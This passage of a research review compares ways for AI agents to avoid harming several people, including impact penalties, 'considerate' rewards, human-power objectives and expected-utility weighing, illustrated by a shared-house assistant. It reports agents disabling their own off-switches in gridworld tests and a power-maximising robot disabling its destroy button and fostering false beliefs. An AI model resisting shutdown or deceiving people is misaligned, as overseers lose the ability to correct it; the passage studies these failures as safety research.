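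Turner and colleagues penalise gains, such as the assistant becoming better at growing vegetables, to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and it can prevent this by disabling the switch. An agent that is off can't achieve any goal, so disabling the switch leaves all its attainable values higher than they would be if it did nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this, but a penalty on all change does. It also discourages the agent from switching itself off, which would lower every value.

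The penalty on gains was proposed to keep the designers in control, not because anyone thought improvements were bad for people, but it can still discourage improvements.

### The early experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small maps that an agent crosses one square at a time. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points from its performance score, but the agent did not observe this deduction. The standard set-up used 30 auxiliary functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

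| Test | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Penalty on losses only | Penalty on all change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into someone who is pacing up and down | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back | Passes | Passes | Passes |
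| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to someone | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch test was the only one in which the penalty on all change did better than the penalty on losses. (Relative reachability, which penalises only losses and used a different baseline here, failed both Correction and Offset.) An agent that can't resist shutdown might therefore do just as well with a penalty on losses.

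Passing Correction also required the agent to look ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed because it compared acting with a single step of doing nothing. After one idle step it could still disable the switch on the next, so it appeared to lose almost nothing by idling. Its penalty for disabling the switch was therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 250 at the usual discount rate. The versions that passed compared sequences of up to nine steps and had perfect models of their worlds, which no household assistant will have.

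The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour in the Options test. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, the designers would have needed an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested the method in SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread chaotically. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Its main reward did not depend on green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final green patterns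 differed from what they would have been without the agent.

In a world this large, an agent can't learn how well it could do on a reward function that treats every state separately. So the researchers had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became its only auxiliary reward. In the standard set-up, the agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, and another 3.9 million learning its task while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

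The penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks. Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, the cautious agent caused 28% as many side effects on the easiest building task, 39% as many on a building task with randomly appearing yellow cells, 63% as many on one with more green cells, and about 75% as many on the removal task. It earned less reward only on the task with more green cells, and it earned 11% more on the task with yellow cells.

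A single auxiliary reward was therefore enough, but not every random reward worked equally well. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random projection of the image, side effects fell by 48% on the task with yellow cells and only slightly on the others. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than using one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Penalizing every cell that differed from its initial state, a much cruder method, protected the green patterns better on two of the tasks, but the agent lost more reward. At a final penalty weight of 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher weights it stopped moving altogether.

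Later work has mostly tried to make the weight less arbitrary. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* points out that the original method gives no principled way to choose the weight and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. It first proves that above some weight the agent always takes the baseline action, then proposes raising the weight after each bad outcome and lowering it after each good one.

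### When every change counts as harm

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a formula that covers most of these methods. The penalty is a weighted sum of f(change in value) over several sources of value. Attainable utility preservation takes f to be the absolute value, while an f that counts only falls in value gives a penalty on losses. Lindner et al. argue that designers have to say something about which effects are good and which are bad, because impact can be either.

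They also describe a problem that gets worse as agents improve. In a chaotic environment, almost anything an agent does will eventually change something large. Merely moving around may alter the weather. An agent that can't foresee this incurs no penalty, but one with an excellent model of physics is penalized for every step. If its designers lower the penalty's weight so that it can move, the penalty may be too small to stop it from causing a hurricane. Making the agent worse at prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because it has to predict side effects to avoid them.

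An experiment by Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, shows that a penalty on all change can stop an agent from rescuing someone. One of their gridworlds is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. A vat with someone trapped inside stood on the agent's shortest route to its goal. An agent trained only to reach the goal smashed the vat to get past, and so rescued the person by accident in 98.7% of episodes. With an added penalty in the style of attainable utility preservation, the agent nearly always left the vat intact and rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes.

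The penalty worked as intended, since smashing a vat is irreversible. To restore the rescues, Tong and colleagues added a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimated by evaluating that situation as if it were its own. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%. In a similar layout with nobody in the vat, the same agent left 99.2% of the vats intact. Acting correctly in both layouts required information about whether anybody would benefit from the damage, which a measure of change alone can't provide.

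### Considering other people

Attainable utility preservation measures what the *agent* could achieve, which is usually, but not always, a guide to what people could achieve. If the household assistant changed the code on the front door without telling Ana and Ben, they would be locked out, but the assistant could still achieve everything it could before.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) has the agent consider other people's prospects instead. The agent has a set of value functions, each of which measures how good a final state *s* would be for someone, and a probability P(V) for each function V. The functions may represent different people, rival hypotheses about one person, or a mixture of the two. The robust rule's list of principals and models has the same structure.

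When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward equal to a "caring coefficient" times one of three quantities:

| Version | Quantity | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Σ P(V) V(s) | The highest average value |
| Worst-case | The lowest V(s) among functions with positive probability | The function with the lowest value |
| Losses-only | Σ P(V) min(V(s), V(s₀)) | No value lower than at the start |

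Here s₀ is the initial state. In the losses-only version, the agent loses reward if it makes V worse than it was at the start, but gains nothing for making it better.

In one of their examples, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others, who will come from different places. Under the expected reward, the agent puts the doll close to most of them. Under the worst-case reward, it puts the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. Under the losses-only reward, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make someone's walk longer. The agent would also leave the doll there under the robust rule.

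The worst-case reward protects only the person who has least, although it may sound more like the robust rule. If Ana started at 20 and Ben at 0, the agent would make a change that lowered Ana's value by 10 and raised Ben's by 5, because the lowest value would rise from 0 to 5.

The main experiments use Craft-World, a gridworld in which agents make boxes from wood with a hammer. Agents lose 1 point for each step, and they can't enter the factory without its only key. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time. The second followed a fixed routine. The first gave its own reward a weight of 1 and the second agent's reward the weight shown in the table.

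| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent kept the key and the second never made a box. By returning the key, the first agent lost 1 point and saved the second 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make it do so. Above a weight of 1, the first agent let the second go first, which moved 8 points to the second without increasing the total. When the agents worked one after the other, a first agent with a high weight carried extra wood to the factory for its successor, although the successor could have fetched it without losing any more points. A small concern for the other agent was therefore enough to get the whole gain in the total here.

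A high weight can also make an agent interfere with others. In another of their examples, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to the second agent, who loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the first agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it takes the long way round. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way round as well. An agent following the robust rule with inaction as its baseline couldn't build the fence, because the third agent would be worse off.

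Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that even under the losses-only reward, the best policy may cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it, because the cap applies to the total of each value function. Suppose a single function adds Ana's utility to Ben's, and changing the heating raises hers by 10 and lowers his by 2. The total rises by 8, so the agent registers no loss. Using separate functions for Ana and Ben prevents her gain from offsetting his loss. But the agent could still damage something Ben values and compensate him with something else, which is acceptable only if its model of Ben is right about how he values one against the other.

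They also leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from and how to put different people's rewards on the same scale. Their agent therefore depends on a good list of models, as the robust rule does, and also needs probabilities and a common scale for rewards.

### How heavy a penalty reproduces the robust rule

The house example shows how a penalty on losses relates to the robust rule. Suppose the assistant's main reward is the expected sum of Ana's and Ben's gains, and each model of each person has its own value function. The assistant scores each job by this expected sum minus a weight *w* times the job's expected losses. The garden's expected loss is 0.5, because only Ben 2 loses, he loses 1, and his probability is one half. For comparison, the table also shows a penalty on all change, which counts gains and losses alike.

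| Action | Expected sum | Expected losses | Expected change | Score, penalising losses | Score, penalising all change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the draught | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 − 3.5w |
| Make a garden | 7 | 0.5 | 8 | 7 − 0.5w | 7 − 8w |
| Change the heating | 8 | 2 | 12 | 8 − 2w | 8 − 12w |

When the assistant penalises losses, it changes the heating if *w* is below 2/3, makes the garden if *w* is between 2/3 and 7, and repairs the draught if *w* is above 7. A heavy enough penalty on losses therefore gives the same answer as the robust rule.

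This holds whenever the list of actions is finite and every model has a positive probability. As the weight grows, the score of any action that might harm someone eventually falls below zero, the score for doing nothing. Admissible actions have no expected losses, so their scores don't change. Once the weight is large enough, the assistant chooses the admissible action with the highest expected sum.

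But the weight that achieves this depends on the case. If Ben 2 had a probability of 1%, the assistant would go on choosing the garden until *w* passed 742. The weight also depends on the size of the gain. The extreme garden from earlier gives Ana 600 units and takes a hundredth of a unit from Ben 2. With the original probabilities, the assistant would make this garden unless *w* was above about 120,000. So at a weight of 10, the assistant avoids the ordinary garden, which could harm Ben, but still makes the extreme one, where Ana gains enormously and Ben loses a trivial amount at most. Many people will find this more sensible than the robust rule.

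The drawback is that somebody has to compare Ana's units with Ben's. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 1.5, as before, lowers the weight at which the repair overtakes the garden from 7 to about 4.7.

Designers could avoid choosing a weight by ranking caution above everything else the agent tries to achieve for people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its agent maximises task reward only after satisfying several safety terms, including a version of the attainable utility preservation penalty. In the house example, an assistant that first minimised expected losses and then maximised the expected sum would choose the repair, whatever the probabilities of the models. An assistant that first minimised all expected change would do nothing.

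The last column of the table shows why. When the assistant penalises all change, it changes the heating at penalty weights below 1/4, makes the garden at weights up to 7/9, and repairs the draught at weights up to 1. Above 1 it does nothing, even though the repair harms nobody under any model, because the penalty on the repair's benefits is then larger than the benefits. The gridworld agents had the same limit. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal, so its score for finishing was 1 − λ and it never finished when λ was above 1.

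This calculation penalizes absolute changes in people's utilities, whereas attainable utility preservation penalizes absolute changes in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Mending a draught might barely affect that ability, in which case the assistant could do the repair even at much higher penalty weights.

As a result, the robust rule protects people's interests under the models on the agent's list, while an impact penalty protects options, including those that matter only under a model nobody has listed. If the assistant has never thought of Ben's mother, the robust rule lets it dig up her parking space for the garden, but a penalty on lost options still counts against doing so.

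The heating is the opposite case, because the penalty barely discourages an action that the robust rule forbids. Turner and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that an action has only a small effect on attainable value if the agent can quickly undo it. If the assistant can turn the heating back at any time, the penalty for setting it to suit Ana is almost zero, even though this leaves Ben uncomfortable all winter.

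An agent could combine the robust rule with a penalty on lost options, first discarding every action that fails the rule and then applying the penalty to those that remain. With only Ben 1 on the assistant's list, the garden and the repair would both pass, and a strong enough penalty would lead it to choose the repair. This combination seems better than either approach alone, although it still has the robust rule's tendency towards inaction.

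### Human power as an objective

Preserving people's options is a cautious aim, but it gives an agent no reason to help them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an agent instead try to extend people's options, without forming beliefs about which ones they want.

They define a person's power by the goals she could achieve. A goal is any set of outcomes she might conceivably want. For each goal *g*, the agent estimates the probability p(g) that she would attain it if she tried, allowing for her habits, her mistakes and what other people are likely to do. With their preferred settings, her power in bits is

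W = log₂ Σ p(g)².

Someone who can reliably choose among four outcomes has 2 bits of power, because log₂ 4 = 2. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes the person can reliably achieve. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, where the person can achieve each of four outcomes with 50% probability, gives 0 bits.

The agent still needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, but it does not need to estimate which goal they have. In the parking example, losing a place to park reduces Ben's power whether or not he or his mother has a car. The agent also does not simply offer as many options as possible, because people make more mistakes when they have too many to choose from.

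Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the gridworld was small and had only one person in it, and the difficulty arises when there are several.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued their own goals nearby. They used a related measure of power, based on how much a person's actions influence what happens over the next three steps, and generated 100 small maps for each of four types of assistant. When the assistant maximised the user's power, the bystander ended up with less power than under a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of the maps, depending on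 the type of assistant. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. When the assistant instead inferred the user's goal and could also freeze the bystander, the figure rose to 96%.

In further tests, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's power. This raised the bystander's power in 52% of the maps where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Extending one person's options without reducing another's is hard when they share a small space, even if the assistant doesn't have to guess what either wants.

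Heitzig and Potham's own way of adding up power is more protective than a simple sum. In its basic form, the score for a group is

−(2^(−W₁) + 2^(−W₂) + … ).

Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit of power each, so the score is −(½ + ½) = −1. If the agent takes away Ben's last choice, his term alone becomes −1. Ana's term stays below zero however much power she gains, so the total falls below −1, and no benefit to Ana can make up for Ben's loss.

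That protection weakens as the group grows. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces each exponent −W with −ξW, where a larger ξ means more aversion to inequality. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking one person's last bit can't be offset by gains to *k* others who have 1 bit each, if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, the value in the gridworld experiment, this guarantee holds against gains to only one other person. Two others who each went from 1 bit to 3 would outweigh Ben's loss. To protect each member of a group of 100 from the other 99, ξ would have to be at least 6.6.

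Smaller losses are not protected in this way. At ξ = 1, if two people each have the same large number of options, the agent can take one option from the first and make up for it by giving two to the second. The robust rule would forbid this if the first person had a use for the lost option under any plausible model. Using human power as the objective is therefore closer to weighing gains against losses than to requiring agreement, although it weighs options instead of satisfaction.

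It does lead the agent to behave well in some ways. Heitzig and Potham show that the agent will sometimes ask people to confirm an order, because an order given by mistake doesn't help them achieve their goals. In their example, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By their formula, asking for confirmation once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wanted from about 89% to 96%, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

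The objective's effect on shutdown is more worrying. In one analysis, a robot can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently remove the power that its help gives people. It may disable the pause button too if its help is valuable enough. This objective can therefore reward an agent for escaping shutdown, which attainable utility preservation penalises, and it gives more useful agents a stronger reason to resist.

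The same reasoning can lead the agent to deceive people. If they would cooperate better if they held false beliefs about one another, the agent may encourage those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power overall. That isn't very reassuring, because the agent would rely on its own calculation of power, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an inaccurate world model could lead it into wishful thinking. They suggest adding a penalty for misleading people and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

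Power also isn't the same as welfare, since an assistant could give Ben more options and leave him colder than before. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent starts out treating all goals alike, then gives more weight to those people turn out to have. This would serve people's actual interests better, but the agent would again need probabilities for what each person wants.

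## The case for weighing expected gains against losses

Instead of giving every preference model a veto, an agent can give each model a probability and each person a weight, then choose the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σᵤ Pᵢ(u) E[u(a)].

Here wᵢ is the weight on principal *i*, and Pᵢ(u) is the probability that *u* is that person's true utility function. The agent doesn't need a baseline, because it compares the actions with one another.

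In the shared house, suppose Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is *w*. Relative to doing nothing, changing the heating scores 10 − 2*w*, making the garden scores 5 + 2*w* and doing the repair scores 1.5 + 2*w*. The assistant therefore changes the heating if *w* is below 1.25 and makes the garden if *w* is above it. As long as Ana's weight is positive, it never chooses the repair, the only job the robust rule permits.

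### What a veto costs

The main argument against the robust rule is that a tiny loss under an improbable model can block a large and probable gain. In the extreme garden from earlier, Ana gains 600 units and Ben 2 loses 0.01 units. If Ben 1 is indifferent to the change and Ben 2 has a probability of 1%, Ben's expected loss is 0.0001 units. An assistant that weighed Ana's gain against Ben's expected loss would refuse only if it counted Ben more than six million times as heavily as Ana.

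The veto can also be bad for the person it protects. In the original garden example, Ben has an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 1. If he faces 100 choices like this, with no other admissible action in any of them, an assistant that always refuses leaves him where he started. One that always accepts gives him an expected gain of 200. He ends up worse off only if fewer than 17 of the choices suit him, and the chance of that is about one in a trillion. But this assumes the assistant's errors are independent. If it has misread Ben in one basic way that affects all 100 choices, gains on some choices won't offset losses on others.

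### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem explains why the scores should be added up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version with three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of risky prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. It is complete and transitive, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which is better, and no prospect is infinitely better or worse than another.
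2. The moral ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

Their short proof for two people uses Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a coconut is worth 0 and a banana 1. An apple is worth *a* to Ann if it is as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and otherwise a coconut. A strawberry's worth to Bob, *s*, is defined the same way. On the moral scale, giving each person a coconut is worth 0 and giving each a banana is worth 1. Let *w* be the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* the moral value of the reverse.

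Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so by the third assumption the tosses are equally good. If *x* is the moral value of giving both people the fruit they like, the first toss is worth x/2. The second is worth (wa + vs)/2, because an apple for Ann alone is worth *a* times as much as a banana for Ann alone, and similarly for Bob. Therefore

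x = wa + vs,

which is a weighted sum of their utilities.

Someone who cares about equality might reject this step, because the second toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. Defenders of the robust rule can instead reject completeness, and Danan and colleagues extended the theorem to cases without it.

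Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't fully cover the assistant's problem. The assistant is unsure whether Ben plans to buy a car, but Ben knows, so the garden isn't a gamble for him in the way that a coin toss is. The theorem supports adding Ana's utility to Ben's, but averaging Ben 1 with Ben 2 requires the further assumption that the agent should treat ignorance about people's tastes like any other risk.

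The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because its utilities describe how people rank risks and may not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have a total of about 3.2. The planner prefers the equal outcome even though total well-being is 10 in both cases.

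Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a partial reply. They start with an observer who ranks risk-free outcomes by adding up well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, the well-being numbers must also work as expected utilities, and every other observer who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of them. But the weights can be unequal. In the house, the choice between the garden and the heating depends on whether Ben counts for more than 1.25 times as much as Ana, and the result doesn't settle that.

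### Learning from behaviour

Russell's proposal for AI applies expected utility to uncertainty about what a person wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes an "assistance game" in which a human knows the payoff function and a machine has to maximise it without knowing it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible payoff function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

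If no more evidence could arrive, an assistant could average its hypotheses about preferences and pursue the result as a fixed goal. The possibility of learning more gives it a reason to defer. Suppose an assistant works for Ben alone and is about to make the garden. If Ben can't stop it, his average gain is 2. If he can, Ben 1 lets it continue and still gains 5, while Ben 2 stops it and gets 0 instead of −1, so the average rises to 2.5. An assistant designed to benefit Ben therefore does better by leaving him the off switch, as long as he uses it sensibly.

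Weighing also lets an agent use evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose Ben lets his driving licence lapse, which is four times as likely if he is Ben 1 as if he is Ben 2. The probability of Ben 1 then rises from 50% to 80%. With equal weights on Ana and Ben, the garden's score rises from 7 to 8.8, above the heating's 8. Under the robust rule, this evidence makes no difference because Ben 2 is still possible.

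*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in Minecraft. An assistant helped a person build a house without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person had in mind. It gained a point for each block it correctly placed or removed and lost a point for each mistake. The assistant learned to predict the probable design and the person's next actions, and used these predictions to plan.

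With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. If the robust rule had protected every possible design, the assistant could hardly have placed a block, since almost any block is wrong in some house. But mistakes in Minecraft are easy to fix. When the assistant built a wall too high, the person broke one block and the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

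Maximising expected reward doesn't guarantee an agent will be active either. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm built almost nothing, because most of its early attempts lost points. A good assistant also needed a good model of human behaviour, and simulated people who only maximised their reward predicted real players' behaviour poorly.

Even in theory, there are limits to what efficient algorithms can guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play the same game many times while both learn. Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, given a standard assumption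 in complexity theory. They also assume that the interaction doesn't affect the human's preferences, which excludes the manipulation that worried Carroll and colleagues.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that being unsure *which* utility function a person has is different from being unsure *whether* she has one. If some of her values can't be compared, the agent is trying to estimate a utility function that doesn't exist.

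### When principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fixed weights work only if the principals have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show this with an example in which a robot divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Suppose the robot will give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this bet to sharing the cake, which would give them 20 each. No robot with fixed weights could carry out the bet. If Alice's share of the total weight is above two thirds, the robot always gives her the cake. If her share is below one third, the robot always gives Bob the cake, and in between it always has them share.

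A Pareto-optimal robot instead multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1. Alice now has 90% of the weight, so the robot gives her the cake. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy must shift weight this way and use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. When people share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's formula.

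The weights can shift drastically. After three independent events that Alice thought 90% likely and Bob thought 10% likely, her weight is 729 times his, although he needs the robot's help as much as before. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and Bob has to keep to the agreement after losing the bet.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, explains that such an agreement might still be worth having because two countries that can't agree on how a shared AI system should treat them may race to build separate ones. A policy that both expect to benefit from makes sharing more attractive.

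But this is spurious unanimity, like Ann and Bill's bet on oil. Sharing gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 40, while the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour. If equal sharing is the baseline, an agent that followed the robust rule and used its own probabilities would refuse this bet too.

### Doubts about probabilities, weights and losers

Both rules can fail if the true model isn't on the agent's list, but weighing can fail even when the true model is listed, because it also relies on probabilities that may be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives Ben 2 a probability of 10% when the evidence supports 90%. It then expects Ben to gain 4.4 from the garden, when it should expect him to lose 0.4. Russell's result that having an assistant is at least as good as having none also depends on assumptions about the assistant's initial probabilities.

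The weights are just as hard to justify, since a utilitarian sum requires comparisons between people, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes. Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts his premises must act *as if* such comparisons made sense. He may be right, but his argument doesn't establish which comparison the assistant should make.

A high total also doesn't compensate the people who lose. Ana gains 10 from the heating and Ben loses 2. If Ana gave Ben something worth 3 to each of them, she would still gain 7 and he would gain 1, so the whole package would pass the robust rule. Without that transfer, Ben is left colder. Defenders of weighing can answer that everyone wins some decisions and loses others, but that helps Ben little if he loses the argument about the heating every winter.

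### What a planner has to know

These difficulties grow with the number of people. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) consider a planner who decides which options to allow people who sometimes choose badly. The ranking of two policies generally depends on the distribution of preferences in the population, unless one policy is Pareto superior.

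One of their examples shows why. Three people live at −0.5, 1 and 2 on a line, and stores could open at 0.5, 1 and 1.6. Each person's utility is minus the squared distance to the store they use. If the planner can open only one store, the store at 1 gives a total utility of −3.25 and the store at 0.5 gives −3.5. But if a fourth person moves in at −0.5, the totals become −5.5 and −4.5, so the store at 0.5 becomes the better choice.

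If everyone always goes to the nearest store, opening all three is at least as good for each person as opening fewer, so the planner doesn't need to know where people live. But if the original three people choose at random, opening all three gives an expected total of about −3.9, which is worse than opening only the store at 1. The planner therefore has to know both what people want and how well they choose.

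Data on outcomes may not help much. Suppose one treatment would work for 60% of patients and another for 70%. Manski and Sheshinski cite a result that puts the success rate anywhere from 30% to 100% if patients choose for themselves. The rate depends on how many patients would benefit from both treatments and how well patients choose between them. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely know enough to find the best policy and should use decision rules designed for uncertainty.

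### Maximin and minimax regret

*Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023) defines two such rules that don't need probabilities. Under maximin, a planner chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the action whose largest regret across the possible states of the world is smallest, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best action for a given state. The possible states can include different hypotheses about what people want.

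The planner can apply either rule to everyone's total welfare or to each person separately. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that the people in a population play the same role for a planner as the possible states do for an individual, so looking only at the worst-off person, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, is like looking only at the worst state. The table applies both rules to the house, first to the sum of Ana's and Ben's gains and then to each of the four models separately.

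| Action | Lowest total | Largest regret in total | Lowest gain under any model | Largest regret under any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Repair the draught | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Make a garden | 3 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Change the heating | 8 | 3 | −2 | 7 |
| *Choice* | *Heating* | *Heating* | *Repair* | *Garden* |

Both rules select the heating when applied to totals, although Ben loses under both of his models. Caution about the total doesn't protect any particular person, because Ana's gain can still offset Ben's loss.

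When the assistant applies maximin to each model's gain, it chooses the repair, as it does under the robust rule. But if every available action harmed somebody, the robust rule would permit none of them, while maximin would select the one with the smallest worst loss. To identify that action, the assistant would have to compare the sizes of Ana's and Ben's losses.

Minimax regret differs more from a veto because it treats a missed gain like a loss. The repair harms nobody, but it leaves Ana 2 with 9 units less than she could have had. The garden's largest regret is only 6, so the assistant chooses it even though Ben might lose 1 unit. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether failing to help someone is as bad as harming them, and the robust rule assumes it isn't.

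*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows how much choices under maximin and minimax regret can differ. A planner knows people's current utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share who would prefer a new policy, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. Under maximin, the planner keeps the status quo whatever the vote. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the new policy if the share who prefer it is larger than the current average utility.

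For example, suppose everyone has a utility of 0.4 under the status quo and 55% prefer the new policy. Keeping the status quo could forgo at most 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 in average utility, while changing could lose at most 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. The planner therefore makes the change, even though 45% of people will be worse off and any one of them could have blocked it under the robust rule.

Manski also mentions rules for planners who can give a range for a probability but not a single figure. An agent could use such a range while requiring that each person gain on average. Suppose the assistant knows only that the probability of Ben 2 is between 10% and 70%. Ben's average gain from the garden is then between 0.8 and 4.4, and Ana gains under both of her models, so the garden passes. The heating still fails, because Ben loses from it at any probability. This seems a sensible compromise, since it stops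 an unlikely model from blocking the garden without letting Ana's gains offset Ben's losses. It requires a defensible range of probabilities and a common scale for Ben 1 and Ben 2.

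## How uncertain and inconsistent preferences shrink the set of permitted actions

The more the models disagree, the fewer actions the robust rule permits an agent to take, and simple geometry shows how quickly the set of permitted actions shrinks.

Suppose the assistant can make small changes to how warm and how quiet the house is. Each change can be drawn as an arrow on a map, with warmer to the east and quieter to the north. Suppose also that each model of the person's preferences is linear, meaning that every extra degree of warmth is worth as much as the last. Under each model, her utility then rises fastest in one direction. She gains from any change that points within 90 degrees of that direction and loses from any that points further away. Each model therefore permits half of all directions (a half-space), and the robust rule permits only the changes that lie in every model's half.

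If Ana cares only about warmth and Ben only about quiet, their favoured directions are 90 degrees apart. Both gain from any change between due east and due north, which makes a cone 90 degrees wide. Now suppose the assistant is unsure of each person's direction by 20 degrees either way. Ana might like a little noise, and Ben might like the house a little cooler. Those two models are 130 degrees apart, and the cone shrinks to 50 degrees. In general, if the favoured directions are φ degrees apart and the uncertainty about each is δ degrees either way, the width of the cone in degrees is

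180 − φ − 2δ.

Each extra degree of uncertainty narrows the cone by two degrees, because it pushes both people's outermost models apart. The last column of the table is for an assistant with ten changes to choose from, each in a random direction.

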